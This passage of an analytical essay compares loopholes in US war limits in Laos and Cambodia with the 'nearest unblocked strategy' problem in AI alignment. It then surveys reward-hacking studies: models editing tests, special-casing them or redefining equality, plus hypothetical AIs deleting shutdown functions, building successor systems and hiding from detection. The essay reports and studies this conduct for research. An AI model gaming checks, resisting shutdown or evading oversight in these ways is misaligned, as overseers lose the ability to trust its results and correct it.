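In Carson's theory, leaders mainly hide a war from people who might demand a bigger one. But Nixon's advisers feared people who wanted a smaller one, and expected protests if the bombing of Cambodia became known. In his reply in Goddard's roundtable, Carson compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife that leaders can use against pressure from either side. He cites Johnson, who fought openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. The open war showed the public that Johnson was acting, while the riskier part stayed secret.

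This is a reasonable account of the mid-1960s, but later events suggest that secrecy was not always necessary. Nixon openly sent troops into Cambodia in 1970 and openly supported the South Vietnamese attack in Laos in 1971, and neither China nor the Soviet Union entered the war in response. Both times he publicly announced limits on the operation, which may have reassured them as much as secrecy could have. This does not prove that openness would have been safe in 1964, only a decade after the Korean War.

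Schuessler doubts that secrecy deserves so much credit for keeping wars limited. He asks why a great-power war should be so hard to avoid if it would be disastrous for everyone. He suspects that governments fight secretly in places where they can accept losing. Laos fits, because Moscow lost interest early and Washington eventually accepted a communist victory. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, points out that an intervention has to be fairly small to stay secret. China could not have rescued North Korea with a small force, so it had to intervene openly.

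If they are right, low stakes and small forces did more to make secrecy possible than secrecy did to keep the war small. But SOG's history shows that secrecy could also keep operations small, since the need for deniability kept large units out of its raids. The same need did not restrain the air war over northern Laos, which grew enormously while officials avoided admitting it.

### People who had no part in the silence

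A Soviet official who learned about the American air war could weigh it against his country's other interests and say nothing, but Laotian villagers were bombed whatever he decided. Kiernan and Owen (2015), in *Making More Enemies than We Kill?*, quote an estimate of nearly a ton of bombs for every person in Laos. The usual total of about two million tons has held up. The anthropologist Holly High suggested in 2008 that the true figure might be 5.7 million, but she later returned to the usual one. By October 1973, according to Country Studies, the Lao government was caring for 378,800 people displaced by the war.

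Some members of Congress knew about the secret operations in Laos. The Washington Times (2009), in an article critical of Senator Symington, reported that 67 senators received briefings on them between 1963 and 1969. Symington himself arranged one for a closed session of the Armed Services Committee in October 1967. If this is right, some of the later outrage in the Senate was overdone. But senators could not debate the briefings publicly, and the cost figures their committees received were far too low.

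In 1975 Kissinger told a Senate committee that the United States had used the CIA to run the war in Laos so that it could avoid a formal admission of American participation "for diplomatic reasons". He suspected that officials had also chosen the agency "because it was less accountable". The diplomatic reason supports Carson, but by raising accountability Kissinger conceded much of what the policy's critics alleged.

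### How many bombs fell on Cambodia

According to The Cambodia Daily, the journalist William Shawcross put the total dropped on Cambodia from March 1969 to August 1973 at 539,129 tons of bombs. In their 2006 article *Bombs Over Cambodia*, Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan used air force data that President Clinton had released to calculate a total of 2,756,941 tons, about five times as much.

Much of this came from a clerical error. High, who was working on the Pentagon's original files, told Kiernan in 2010 that every bomb-load weight in one of the two main databases ended in a zero. She inferred that the whole column was ten times too large. When she divided by ten, her results matched other published figures, such as the tonnage for the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Her total for Cambodia was at least 472,313 tons.

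Owen and Kiernan revised their estimate down to around 500,000 tons that June. They still asked High to release her database, partly because they could not see why a tenfold error would produce a fivefold overestimate. She may have found the extra zero in only one of the two databases, which could explain the mismatch. The withdrawn figure has continued to circulate, including in The Phnom Penh Post.

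The corrected total may be too low. High told Kiernan that the records probably understate the bombing and that falsification is one of their faults. The false entries that hid Menu from Congress may therefore still distort historians' estimates.

Menu accounts for only about a fifth of the half-million tons. Nearly half fell in the last six months of the bombing, according to Cultural Survival, and by then the public knew that the United States was bombing Cambodia. So secrecy does not directly explain most of the destruction, although Congress might have acted sooner if it had known about the first fourteen months.

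Nobody has a firm count of the dead. Kiernan estimated in 1989 that the bombing killed between 50,000 and 150,000 people. PolitiFact reports that he based this on where the bombs fell, the tonnage and anecdotal evidence. The Phnom Penh Post says most scholars agree that civilian casualties were at least in the tens of thousands. Owen and Kiernan later questioned the 1989 range using a tonnage figure that was too high, and their argument lost its basis when they corrected the figure. The error does not affect the range, for which Kiernan used a total of 539,000 tons.

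Owen and Kiernan also called more than 10 per cent of the bombing indiscriminate, because the database lists 3,580 sites with "unknown" targets and another 8,238 with no target. Some of those entries may reflect poor record-keeping rather than careless bombing. In August 1973 a B-52 bombed Neak Luong by mistake. A survivor named Ny told The Intercept (2023) that the bombing killed her uncle and two of her nephews.

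### Did the bombing help the Khmer Rouge?

Kiernan and Owen argue that the bombing pushed the Vietnamese communists deeper into Cambodia, where they had more contact with the Khmer Rouge, and turned ordinary Cambodians towards an insurgency that had seemed unlikely to succeed. They cite the insurgency's growth from possibly 1,000 guerrillas in 1969 to more than 200,000 troops and militia in 1973.

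Lon Nol's coup, Sihanouk's decision to side with the insurgents, and the civil war that followed could each have brought the Khmer Rouge recruits even without the bombing, so the timing does not isolate the bombing's effect. The comparison may also exaggerate how much the fighting force grew, because the starting figure is a guess and the final figure includes militia.

A stronger study would compare recruitment in bombed villages with recruitment in similar villages that weren't bombed. It would have to allow for the possibility that the air force bombed places where the communists were already strong. Survivors' accounts can show that some people joined because of the bombs, but not how many would have joined anyway.

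Kiernan wrote in 1989 that the Khmer Rouge's leaders could "in no way" escape responsibility for genocide, and that Nixon and Kissinger could not escape judgement for the bombing. The bombing was plausibly one of several causes of the Khmer Rouge's growth, but it is much harder to show that it was the decisive one. If it was even one of the causes, it helped to spread the war inside Cambodia, the country the limit was supposed to keep out of the war.

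### What the CIA expected in February 1969

On 20 February 1969, less than a month before Menu began, the CIA's *Reactions to a US Course of Action* (1969) considered what would happen if the communists launched major offensives against South Vietnamese cities and the United States then attacked the Cambodian bases.

The analysts thought Sihanouk might make only a "perfunctory protest" about one or two air strikes in the remote north-east, or might ignore them. Repeated attacks, or attacks on populated areas, would "wreck any chance of reconciliation" with him for some time. They predicted the press and radio would reveal any large campaign, even if the government did not announce it. Hanoi would exploit the attacks for propaganda but would not abandon the Paris peace talks for good. Moscow would join in the propaganda but would probably judge that Washington still wanted an early end to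 the war.

Nixon chose the repeated attacks that the analysts had warned about, and most of the target areas were well south of the remote north-east. Yet Sihanouk restored relations with the United States that July, and the Paris talks continued. Hanoi said nothing about the bombing. *The New York Times* reported it within two months, as the analysts would have expected, but the article had little effect.

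The communist attacks that preceded Menu were smaller than the offensives the CIA's analysts had assumed in their paper. Even so, the silence held better in the short run than they had expected, which favours Carson's side of the argument. They seem to have underestimated how far Hanoi would keep quiet to hide its own troops in Cambodia.

Cambodia did not stay out of the war for long. Sihanouk lost power within a year of the first bombing raid, though it is uncertain how much the bombing contributed to his fall. Analysts had warned that American ground operations would drive communist troops deeper into Cambodia, and this happened after Nixon sent the army in.

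### Whose limit was it?

Winter-Levy asks how to judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable desire to avoid a wider war. The answer depends partly on who can release a government from a promise. Keeping foreign soldiers out of Laos would have reassured Moscow and Beijing, but the United States had made the same promise to the Lao government and the other signatories. It also owed its own Congress an honest account of the war. Khrushchev could choose not to insist on the Protocol, but he had no right to excuse an American president from answering to Congress or to accept the bombing on behalf of Lao or Cambodian farmers.

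Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, argues that voters in a democracy who discover a covert intervention may feel that their leader has subverted checks and balances, even if they would have supported the intervention itself. Laird's position shows that support for an intervention is separate from support for its secrecy, because he favoured bombing the Cambodian bases but wanted to do it publicly. Carson suggests that a closed briefing can reassure hawkish legislators that the president is doing something, but such a briefing does not give Congress a vote.

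Secrecy may have protected the wording of the limits in one respect. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as the state practice that forms customary international law. On this reasoning, the secret bombing of 1969 left the law of neutrality unchanged, while Stevenson's public defence of the 1970 ground operation gave later governments a broader exception to cite. In a related argument about nuclear weapons, Carson and Allison Carnegie say that publicising one country's violation can lead others to doubt that anyone is complying. But because Stevenson made his case publicly, other lawyers could answer it.

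A secret operation could preserve one limit and break another. The unacknowledged war in Laos probably helped Washington and Moscow avoid an open confrontation there, though the low stakes also helped. The false reports on Cambodia may have made it easier for Sihanouk and Hanoi to stay quiet, but they also prevented Congress from deciding whether to pay for the bombing. Congress was eventually able to use its power over spending to stop the air war in Cambodia because, by 1973, that war was no longer secret.

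## The nearest unblocked strategy problem

When Congress banned an activity in Laos or Cambodia, the executive branch could often switch to a similar one that the ban did not name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described the same problem for AI systems in Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy. If programmers penalise the plan that a system rates highest, the system may well choose the most similar plan that is not penalised.

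His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new one. Eventually they penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, and when they penalise that, to pay humans to do it. After another patch, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

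Once the programmers penalise the campaign too, the AI goes back to the rubbish and the problem seems solved. But the AI becomes more capable, until nobody can edit it against its will. It then finds an option that no penalty covers, which is to alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates and look after their twitching bodies.

In this story, the programmers change how the AI scores its plans, and the AI picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, so it never disobeys anyone. Yudkowsky also makes the programmers' job easy by assuming that, until the end, they can see the AI's plans in advance and it neither deceives them nor resists their changes.

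### How a ban changes the choice

An optimizer is a person, organisation or program that searches for the plan that scores highest on its goal. Let A be the set of plans it can find and B the set of banned plans. Each plan *a* has value V(*a*) to the optimizer and does harm H(*a*) to whatever the limit was meant to protect. The optimizer chooses whichever plan in A but not in B has the highest V.

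A patch is a new prohibition that someone adds after seeing an unwanted action. It enlarges B, so the optimizer moves from its old choice, *a*, to the best plan still allowed, *a′*. This reduces the harm by H(*a*) − H(*a′*), which is large only if *a′* differs from *a* in the respect the limit was meant to address.

Each new ban lowers the value of the chosen plan or leaves it unchanged, because the planner has fewer options. H plays no part in the choice, so the harm can rise if the next-best plan is worse for everyone else. A wider search makes A larger, which cannot leave the planner worse off but may raise or lower the harm. A patched system may therefore behave well for years and then badly, even though no rule has changed.

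The figures in this table are invented. They describe a government that wants to fight in a neighbouring country and a limit meant to keep that country out of the war.

| Plan | Value to the planner | Harm to the limit's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 10 | 9 |
| Air strikes | 9 | 8 |
| Paid foreign troops | 7 | 6 |
| Equipment only | 3 | 1 |

Without a limit, the planner sends ground troops and the harm is 9. If the limit bans ground troops, the planner switches to air strikes and the harm is 8. If it bans air strikes too, the planner pays foreign troops to fight and the harm is 6. A third ban, on paid foreign troops, reduces the harm to 1. The third ban removes 5 points of harm, compared with 3 for the first two combined.

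A single ban on all combat that the government pays for would reach 1 at once. The planner would also lose 7 points of value in one step, compared with only 1 point under the ban on ground troops. The planner therefore has much more reason to oppose the broad ban before anyone adopts it.

A ban has no immediate effect if it forbids something the planner was not going to do. The 1969 ban on American ground combat troops in Laos, for example, only began to matter in February 1971, when it kept American infantry out of the South Vietnamese attack there.

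Even the broad ban works only if the planner cannot find another plan just outside it. Suppose one such plan is to send advisers to direct troops paid by another government, with a value of 6 and a harm of 5. The ban on paid combat does not clearly cover this, so the harm would be 5 instead of 1.

A rule change can also create new options. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to keep some of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front, which the rules allowed. The organisers made the swap slower from 1982, but Lenat reported that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One was to scuttle a damaged ship so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

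### When the problem should appear

Arbital gives three conditions under which it expects the problem to recur. One is that the system is searching for something that serves its goal, so a plan close to the banned one may serve it too. Another is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the nearby plans. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it, but nobody can check every chemical that might act like heroin.

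The remaining condition is that the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Chess programmers can define a win exactly, so they do not have to keep patching the program's definition of a good result. "Poisonous" sounds just as simple, but the boundary between poisonous and non-poisonous molecules is very complicated. An instruction to do something "but not in a bad way" may be just as complicated to define.

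This last condition suggests a reason, besides Nixon's political weakness, why Congress's ban of July 1973 was harder to get around than the 1962 Protocol on Laos. The ban's sponsors wanted American forces to stop fighting in four named countries, and they could write almost all of that goal into the law. The Protocol was supposed to keep Laos out of other countries' wars, which its drafters had to approximate by listing who was barred from Laos.

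### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes a problem as patch-resistant if most simple solutions will fail to remove it because it reappears in another form. The term is a warning against the obvious fixes and does not necessarily mean that the problem is unsolvable.

Patch resistance arises partly because some actions help with almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if nobody turns it off, so many plans involve avoiding shutdown. In the article's example, programmers give an AI a shutdown function, which it deletes. They penalise deletion, and it writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and it builds a second system to pursue its goals while it is off.

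The other source of the problem is the complexity of what people value. Programmers who want an AI to do good might reward it for making people smile, since smiles usually go with happiness. When it proposes pinning people's lips into a smile, they switch the goal to the brain states behind smiling, and it proposes giving people heroin. If they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce its own opiates.

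*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of cases in which AI systems exploited their instructions, says designers can either revise what they reward or enforce a constraint they had left implicit, but warns that the boundary between these repairs is fuzzy. Arbital's examples include both, since the programmers add constraints to protect the shutdown button and revise the goal from smiles to brain states. If Yudkowsky is right, switching from one type of repair to the other will not be enough.

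Arbital also describes a case in which the patching eventually stopped. Early AI researchers tried to express in logic that a ringing alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake, and they kept having to add special cases. Better patches would not have helped, because logic was a poor way to express the problem. A causal model, which represents burglars and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm, produces all the right inferences compactly. The article raises the possibility that alignment researchers will find safety properties with a similarly simple core, but also that human values have no such core.

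### Objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky beneath the original article that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise a stated goal and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He took the problem as a reason to avoid designs with an explicit goal. Yudkowsky thought the disagreement might be about whether advanced systems would search for the maximum of something in a rich domain. He expected that they would, including the systems Christiano favoured, which act on what a human would approve of.

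A later objection is that modern systems understand instructions much better than the happiness machine did. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects badly specified instructions to be "a relatively small part" of the whole problem. A good butler does not need a list of forbidden ways to prevent cancer, and current AI models already follow instructions with much the same common sense. Carlsmith adds that the most dangerous acts, such as killing people or sabotaging research, would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instruction.

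A current language model does not interpret a request to make people happy as a request to give them heroin, which is a strong objection to the happiness story as a forecast. But Carlsmith says that the system must obey the intention behind an instruction as well as understand it, and he thinks reliable obedience is very hard to get. American officials in Laos fully understood the Protocol's purpose, as Blaufarb's study shows, but they also wanted to win the war.

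People also disagree about how much of human values a language model has already learned by reading. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post about two papers accepted for a 2026 conference, argues for mathematical lower bounds on how difficult alignment is. A critic suggested that training on text might supply the complicated concept, so that developers only have to point to it. The reply was that constructing the pointer already means choosing among a huge number of possible concepts. The critic accepted this but answered that some information is far easier to obtain than other information, and text is plentiful. The two points are compatible, because a lower bound on how much information is necessary doesn't determine how hard that information is to obtain.

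Experiments on penalising cheating and closing loopholes have had mixed results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when researchers penalised the cheating they detected in training, a model also cheated less on programming tests it had not trained on. The rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one test and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated regulations and wrote rules to close each loophole the models found, but many of these rules addressed the wording of a trick without blocking its mechanism.

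Developers might also accept that patches are imperfect and try to patch well. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing early advanced systems so thoroughly that developers can catch and correct a misaligned one, even if nobody has solved alignment. Yudkowsky argues mainly about large gains in capability, after which behaviour that had needed many patches is likely to fail. The two positions conflict only if developers treat success with early systems as proof that the same corrections will work on much stronger ones.

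### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed treating the patches as evidence of what people want. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. After more rules about blue, red and black vases, a sensible robot would infer that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong hoped that a system with enough varied examples could also infer prohibitions unlike any of them, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

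This became part of a larger project. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, describes how to take a concept defined in one setting and extend it safely to a more general one. It argues that alignment needs this because concepts shift as the world changes. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a system that can recognise a hot dog and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong also discussed whether a concept has only one correct extension.

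The patches of December 1969 to February 1972 can be read in more than one way. Congress may have wanted to keep American soldiers and advisers off the ground in Laos and Cambodia, or it may have wanted the United States out of both wars. The first reading fits the text better, because Congress had repeatedly left air operations out of its restrictions. But by 1973 a majority wanted the bombing to stop, so the second reading better predicted what came next. A system that learned from the patches would need to know what Congress had deliberately allowed as well as what it had banned.

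It might also learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. People write patches for the behaviour they notice, so every patch is consistent with the rule "do not get caught". If a person signals approval by pressing a button, "make the person press the button" may be the simplest rule that fits all the data. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this problem in a hypothetical system that learns much as a brain does. Training could fit the system's motives so closely to the feedback that it would exploit every error in that feedback, for instance by forcing people to give positive feedback.

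Some readers found Armstrong's vase rules unrealistic. They argued that a child whose grandfather shouts at them for breaking a white vase knows not to break blue ones either, and that competent programmers would write equally general patches. Armstrong meant the example only as an illustration. But the child understands the general rule because they already know roughly why their grandfather is angry. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes an attempt to give the company's models this kind of knowledge directly, by explaining why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

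### Where Indochina fits the pattern

The formal account predicts that a planner whose best plan is blocked will turn to the next most valuable one. The use of air strikes and foreign troops while American infantry were banned doesn't by itself confirm this, because the planner might have chosen them anyway. The Hmong army, for example, existed before the Protocol.

Better evidence comes from what changed after a limit took effect. After the military advisory group left Laos in 1962, other people took over its work. When the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, it sent aircraft to Laos instead. Nixon bombed the Cambodian bases after his advisers had ruled out new strikes on the North.

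The harm did not fall steadily in these cases. The bombing halt spared people in North Vietnam but made the air war worse for people in northern Laos, whom it was never meant to protect. In the formal account, H measures only the harm that a limit was meant to prevent, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

Sometimes the substitute was an improvement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial*, political leaders would not let the air force fully use B-52s against North Vietnam, where they could have bombed large areas at night and in bad weather. This encouraged the air force to look for ways to make fighter aircraft more precise, and by the end of the war it had laser-guided bombs. If the restriction was partly meant to limit destruction, these bombs served that purpose better. A nearest unblocked strategy is harmful only when the planner's preferred alternatives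 have the same fault as the banned one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

#### A government has many goals

The formal account assumes one planner with one ranking of plans, but the American government had several planners with different rankings. *Stennis Slams McNamara*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a Senate subcommittee's statement that civilian leaders "consistently overruled" the Joint Chiefs' unanimous recommendations for a harder air campaign against North Vietnam. Sullivan and the State Department blocked some military requests, and Major Knight exposed the records he had helped to falsify.

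These divisions slowed the search for loopholes. An officer with an idea had to persuade an embassy, a regional command and often two departments, and any of them could refuse or leak it. A single AI planner could compare thousands of plans without consulting anyone who disagreed. Congress took more than three and a half years to go from its first ban to the cut-off. A system that found its next plan within minutes could try several substitutes before a person noticed the first.

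Having several agencies also made some loopholes easier to use. The Protocol displaced one American agency from Laos, and others took over its tasks. Developers could have the same problem with a group of AI systems if they forbid one system from doing a task that it can pass to another. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI tries this when it plans to build a separate machine.

#### Some loopholes were intentional

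The people who set limits in Indochina often used the gaps in them. Meeker wanted any promise to Cambodia to leave room for self-defence, and Church chose not to restrict the bombing of Laos. A self-imposed limit can be a compromise that includes a gap somebody insisted on and every party can see.

By contrast, AI developers normally want a rule to achieve its purpose, so a gap is usually a mistake. But some gaps are deliberate permissions, and a planner that follows only the wording will use both kinds in the same way. A planner that avoids anything resembling a banned plan will refuse useful work its developers meant to allow. Faster search makes a mistaken gap more harmful, because developers have less time to discover which gaps they didn't intend.

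#### Officials sometimes refused

The optimizer in the formal account always selects the most valuable plan that is still allowed, but real officials sometimes rejected such plans, for mixed reasons. The Johnson administration refused deeper attacks on Cambodia, and Sullivan sometimes judged a request by the purpose of his rules.

The planners also shared some of the aims behind the limit. A U.S. Air Force history lists protecting Lao neutrality as one purpose of the war in northern Laos, so an official there could see damage to that neutrality as a failure of his own mission. The planner in the invented example, by contrast, gives the harm no weight.

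In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith hopes to build AI systems that reject certain actions in themselves, whatever the long-term results. He argues that such motives can be imperfect and still safe, because they only have to hold up in the dangerous situations a system actually meets and don't have to describe an ideal future. The officials who said no are mild evidence that an agent can pursue a goal and still refuse some effective ways to reach it.

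Carlsmith concedes that a system with both long-term goals and motives of this kind might still find the nearest unblocked strategy, a plan that its scruples happen not to rule out. The risk grows with the number of plans it considers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system's scruples have a 99 per cent chance of ruling out each harmful plan, independently of the others. The chance that they rule out every harmful plan is about 90 per cent if the system considers ten, but below 1 per cent if it considers 500.

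This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes independence. A firm objection to killing people would rule out thousands of plans at once, much as a ban on all combat covers both aircraft and infantry. The number of plans matters much less when one principle excludes most of them.

#### Menu was blocked

The formal account cannot represent a concealed breach such as Menu, because it removes a banned plan from the list completely.

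A ban often amounts only to a penalty for getting caught. In the invented example, suppose that ground troops and air strikes are both banned and that the planner loses 5 points if exposed. Ground troops are too conspicuous to hide, so they are worth only 5. If secret air strikes have a one-in-five chance of exposure, their expected penalty is 1 point and they are still worth 8, more than the 7 points for paid foreign troops, which are allowed. Better wording would not change this calculation, but certain exposure would reduce the value of the air strikes to 4.

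In Yudkowsky's story, the AI loses 100 points for administering heroin whether or not anyone sees it, but people who train real systems can usually penalise only what they detect. A planner that searches widely might therefore look for ways to avoid detection as well as for gaps in the rules. Hiding the Menu bombings took the unwitting help of air force clerks, but an AI system that produces its own logs would not need such help.

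## What AI systems do when a shortcut is forbidden

Researchers can use real models to run a small version of Yudkowsky's story about an imaginary happiness machine. They give a model a task, forbid or block an easy way to score well, and see what it does. Most of these experiments use programming tasks scored by automatic tests. When an AI system meets the stated terms of a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose, researchers call it specification gaming, reward hacking or cheating.

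### Asking a model not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported the results of rewording a task on which a model usually cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints them.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to approaches that whoever set the task probably had in mind | 95% |
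| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A statement that the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the additions came close to stopping the cheating, and the differences between them probably mean little. Every rate is a multiple of five per cent, which suggests about twenty runs of each version. With so few runs, a gap of ten or fifteen points could be chance.

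*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of whether an AI cheats because it does not realise that its shortcut is unwelcome. The AI was asked to train a model but copied a reference model instead. It still did this after the experimenter added a sentence saying that copying was not allowed. Fragments of its reasoning from the experiment included "There's a hack" and "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", which suggest that it was not confused about the task.

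Another informal test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, compared five models in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being explicitly told not to. The results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, so the cheating rate from a single prompt is a poor guide to a model's general behavior.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is an honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making the tests contradict the task. It uses 103 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files. One version of each problem changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. A model can pass only by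 violating the task description, so its pass rate is its cheating rate.

The experiment covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench problems with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

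All the instructions forbade changing the tests. Some models changed them anyway, which was a breach. Others left the tests alone and wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, gave different answers on successive calls, or redefined "equals" so that a comparison always succeeded. These methods complied with the ban but defeated its purpose, so they were loopholes in it.

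On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which they did in more than 79 per cent of classified cases. These models mostly broke the rule instead of finding the nearest permitted alternative. GPT-5 and o3 varied more, using each of the four methods in more than 14 per cent of their cases. But Zhong and colleagues had based the SWE-bench instructions on their strictest wording, which also told the model not to tailor its code to the tests, so even the ingenious methods broke the instructions.

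The researchers compared four wordings of the instructions on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them, which was impossible on these problems. The next dropped the order to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under both of these wordings. The strictest told the model to examine the tests critically and, if it found a fault, to stop and explain the problem. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's fell to 33 per cent.

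That effect is very large, but it was smaller on more realistic work. On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, moving from a loose wording to a strict one reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. The strictest wording also changed several things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. One that may have mattered is that it gave the model something else to do. When models could flag a faulty SWE-bench task for a human and quit, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

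Zhong and colleagues also restricted models' access to the test files. Making the files read-only stopped models from editing them, which worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1 because it had relied on editing. Some models still cheated in other ways, such as by recognising particular tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks.

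Models still used other methods when they had read-only access, but this does not prove that they switched, because they may have been using those methods all along. If they used those methods more often once they could no longer edit, that would be evidence of switching.

### A general rule compared with a list of bans

*ImpossibleBench* used tests with deliberately planted faults. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) instead used nine programming problems whose tests were already faulty, mostly because they rejected correct answers. Eight recent models attempted each problem five times under each set of instructions, for 360 runs per set. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the model hard-coded answers or edited the test files.

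A short instruction defined reward hacking as any approach that passes the evaluation without a correct, general solution. It told the model to leave the task unfinished if it could not comply. A longer policy document repeated the definition and added an explicitly incomplete list of banned acts. In another version, the model had the policy and a tool for reporting faults to a human.

| Instructions | All eight models | Claude Fable 5 | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
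|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 23.6% | 11.1% | 37.8% | 24.4% |
| Definition only | 16.9% | 0% | 26.7% | 48.9% |
| Definition and list of bans | 9.7% | 0% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
| Definition, list and reporting tool | 5.3% | 0% | 0% | 17.8% |

Adding the list reduced cheating further, even though the definition already covered everything on it. This is some evidence that naming particular acts helps even when a general rule forbids them. But the policy was also a separate document, and a model may take a formal policy more seriously than a few lines in its instructions.

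Four of the eight models never cheated under the policy forbidding it, and six never did when they also had the reporting tool. Each of these results comes from 45 runs, so the true rate of cheating could still be a few per cent. One of the four, Kimi K2.7 Code, had cheated in only four of its 45 runs without the policy.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, cheated more often with the short definition, in 22 of 45 runs compared with 11 when the instructions did not mention cheating. The increase could partly be chance, since Gomez tested many combinations of model and instruction, but the definition clearly did not reduce its cheating.

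Under the policy, canned answers fell from 50 runs to 12 and edits to the test files fell from 35 to 23. Since both kinds of cheating declined, this suggests the policy did not just push models from one to the other. But the policy banned both, so the results do not show what the models would have done if it had banned only one.

The reporting tool reduced cheating to 15 per cent even without the policy. Across the two sets of instructions that included the tool, models filed 154 reports and cheated in only two of those runs. Besides offering the tool, the instructions described reporting as always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez excluded six other models because they rarely or never cheated, so the averages overstate how often current models cheat on these problems.

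A narrow ban can also work well in one kind of task and poorly in another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter. It had too few valid sales to meet its quota, but it could reach the quota by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's.

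When the researchers explicitly forbade the exploit in each setting, cheating fell almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the programming tasks. Overall, the ban reduced cheating by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated before. The researchers knew exactly which exploit to forbid, but they warn that developers usually would not.

The researchers also tried telling models what to do if a task was impossible. In a data-entry task with a missing file, models could skip the affected item, and the rate of invented answers fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. A similar option worked less well in programming.

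### Deciding what counts as cheating

When a model cheats on a test, evaluators have to decide how to score the result. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

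| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. METR's definition of cheating includes both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows, so it covers what would be loopholes in Indochina as well as what would be breaches. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions.

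Gomez's figures have a similar weakness. In the four main conditions, which exclude the short definition, 193 runs counted as cheating. In 70 of these, more than a third, the model edited a test file but also submitted a correct program. Because the tests were faulty, some of those edits may have been repairs. The 70 runs would not count as cheating if only the final program mattered, but the policy forbade editing tests whether or not the program was correct.

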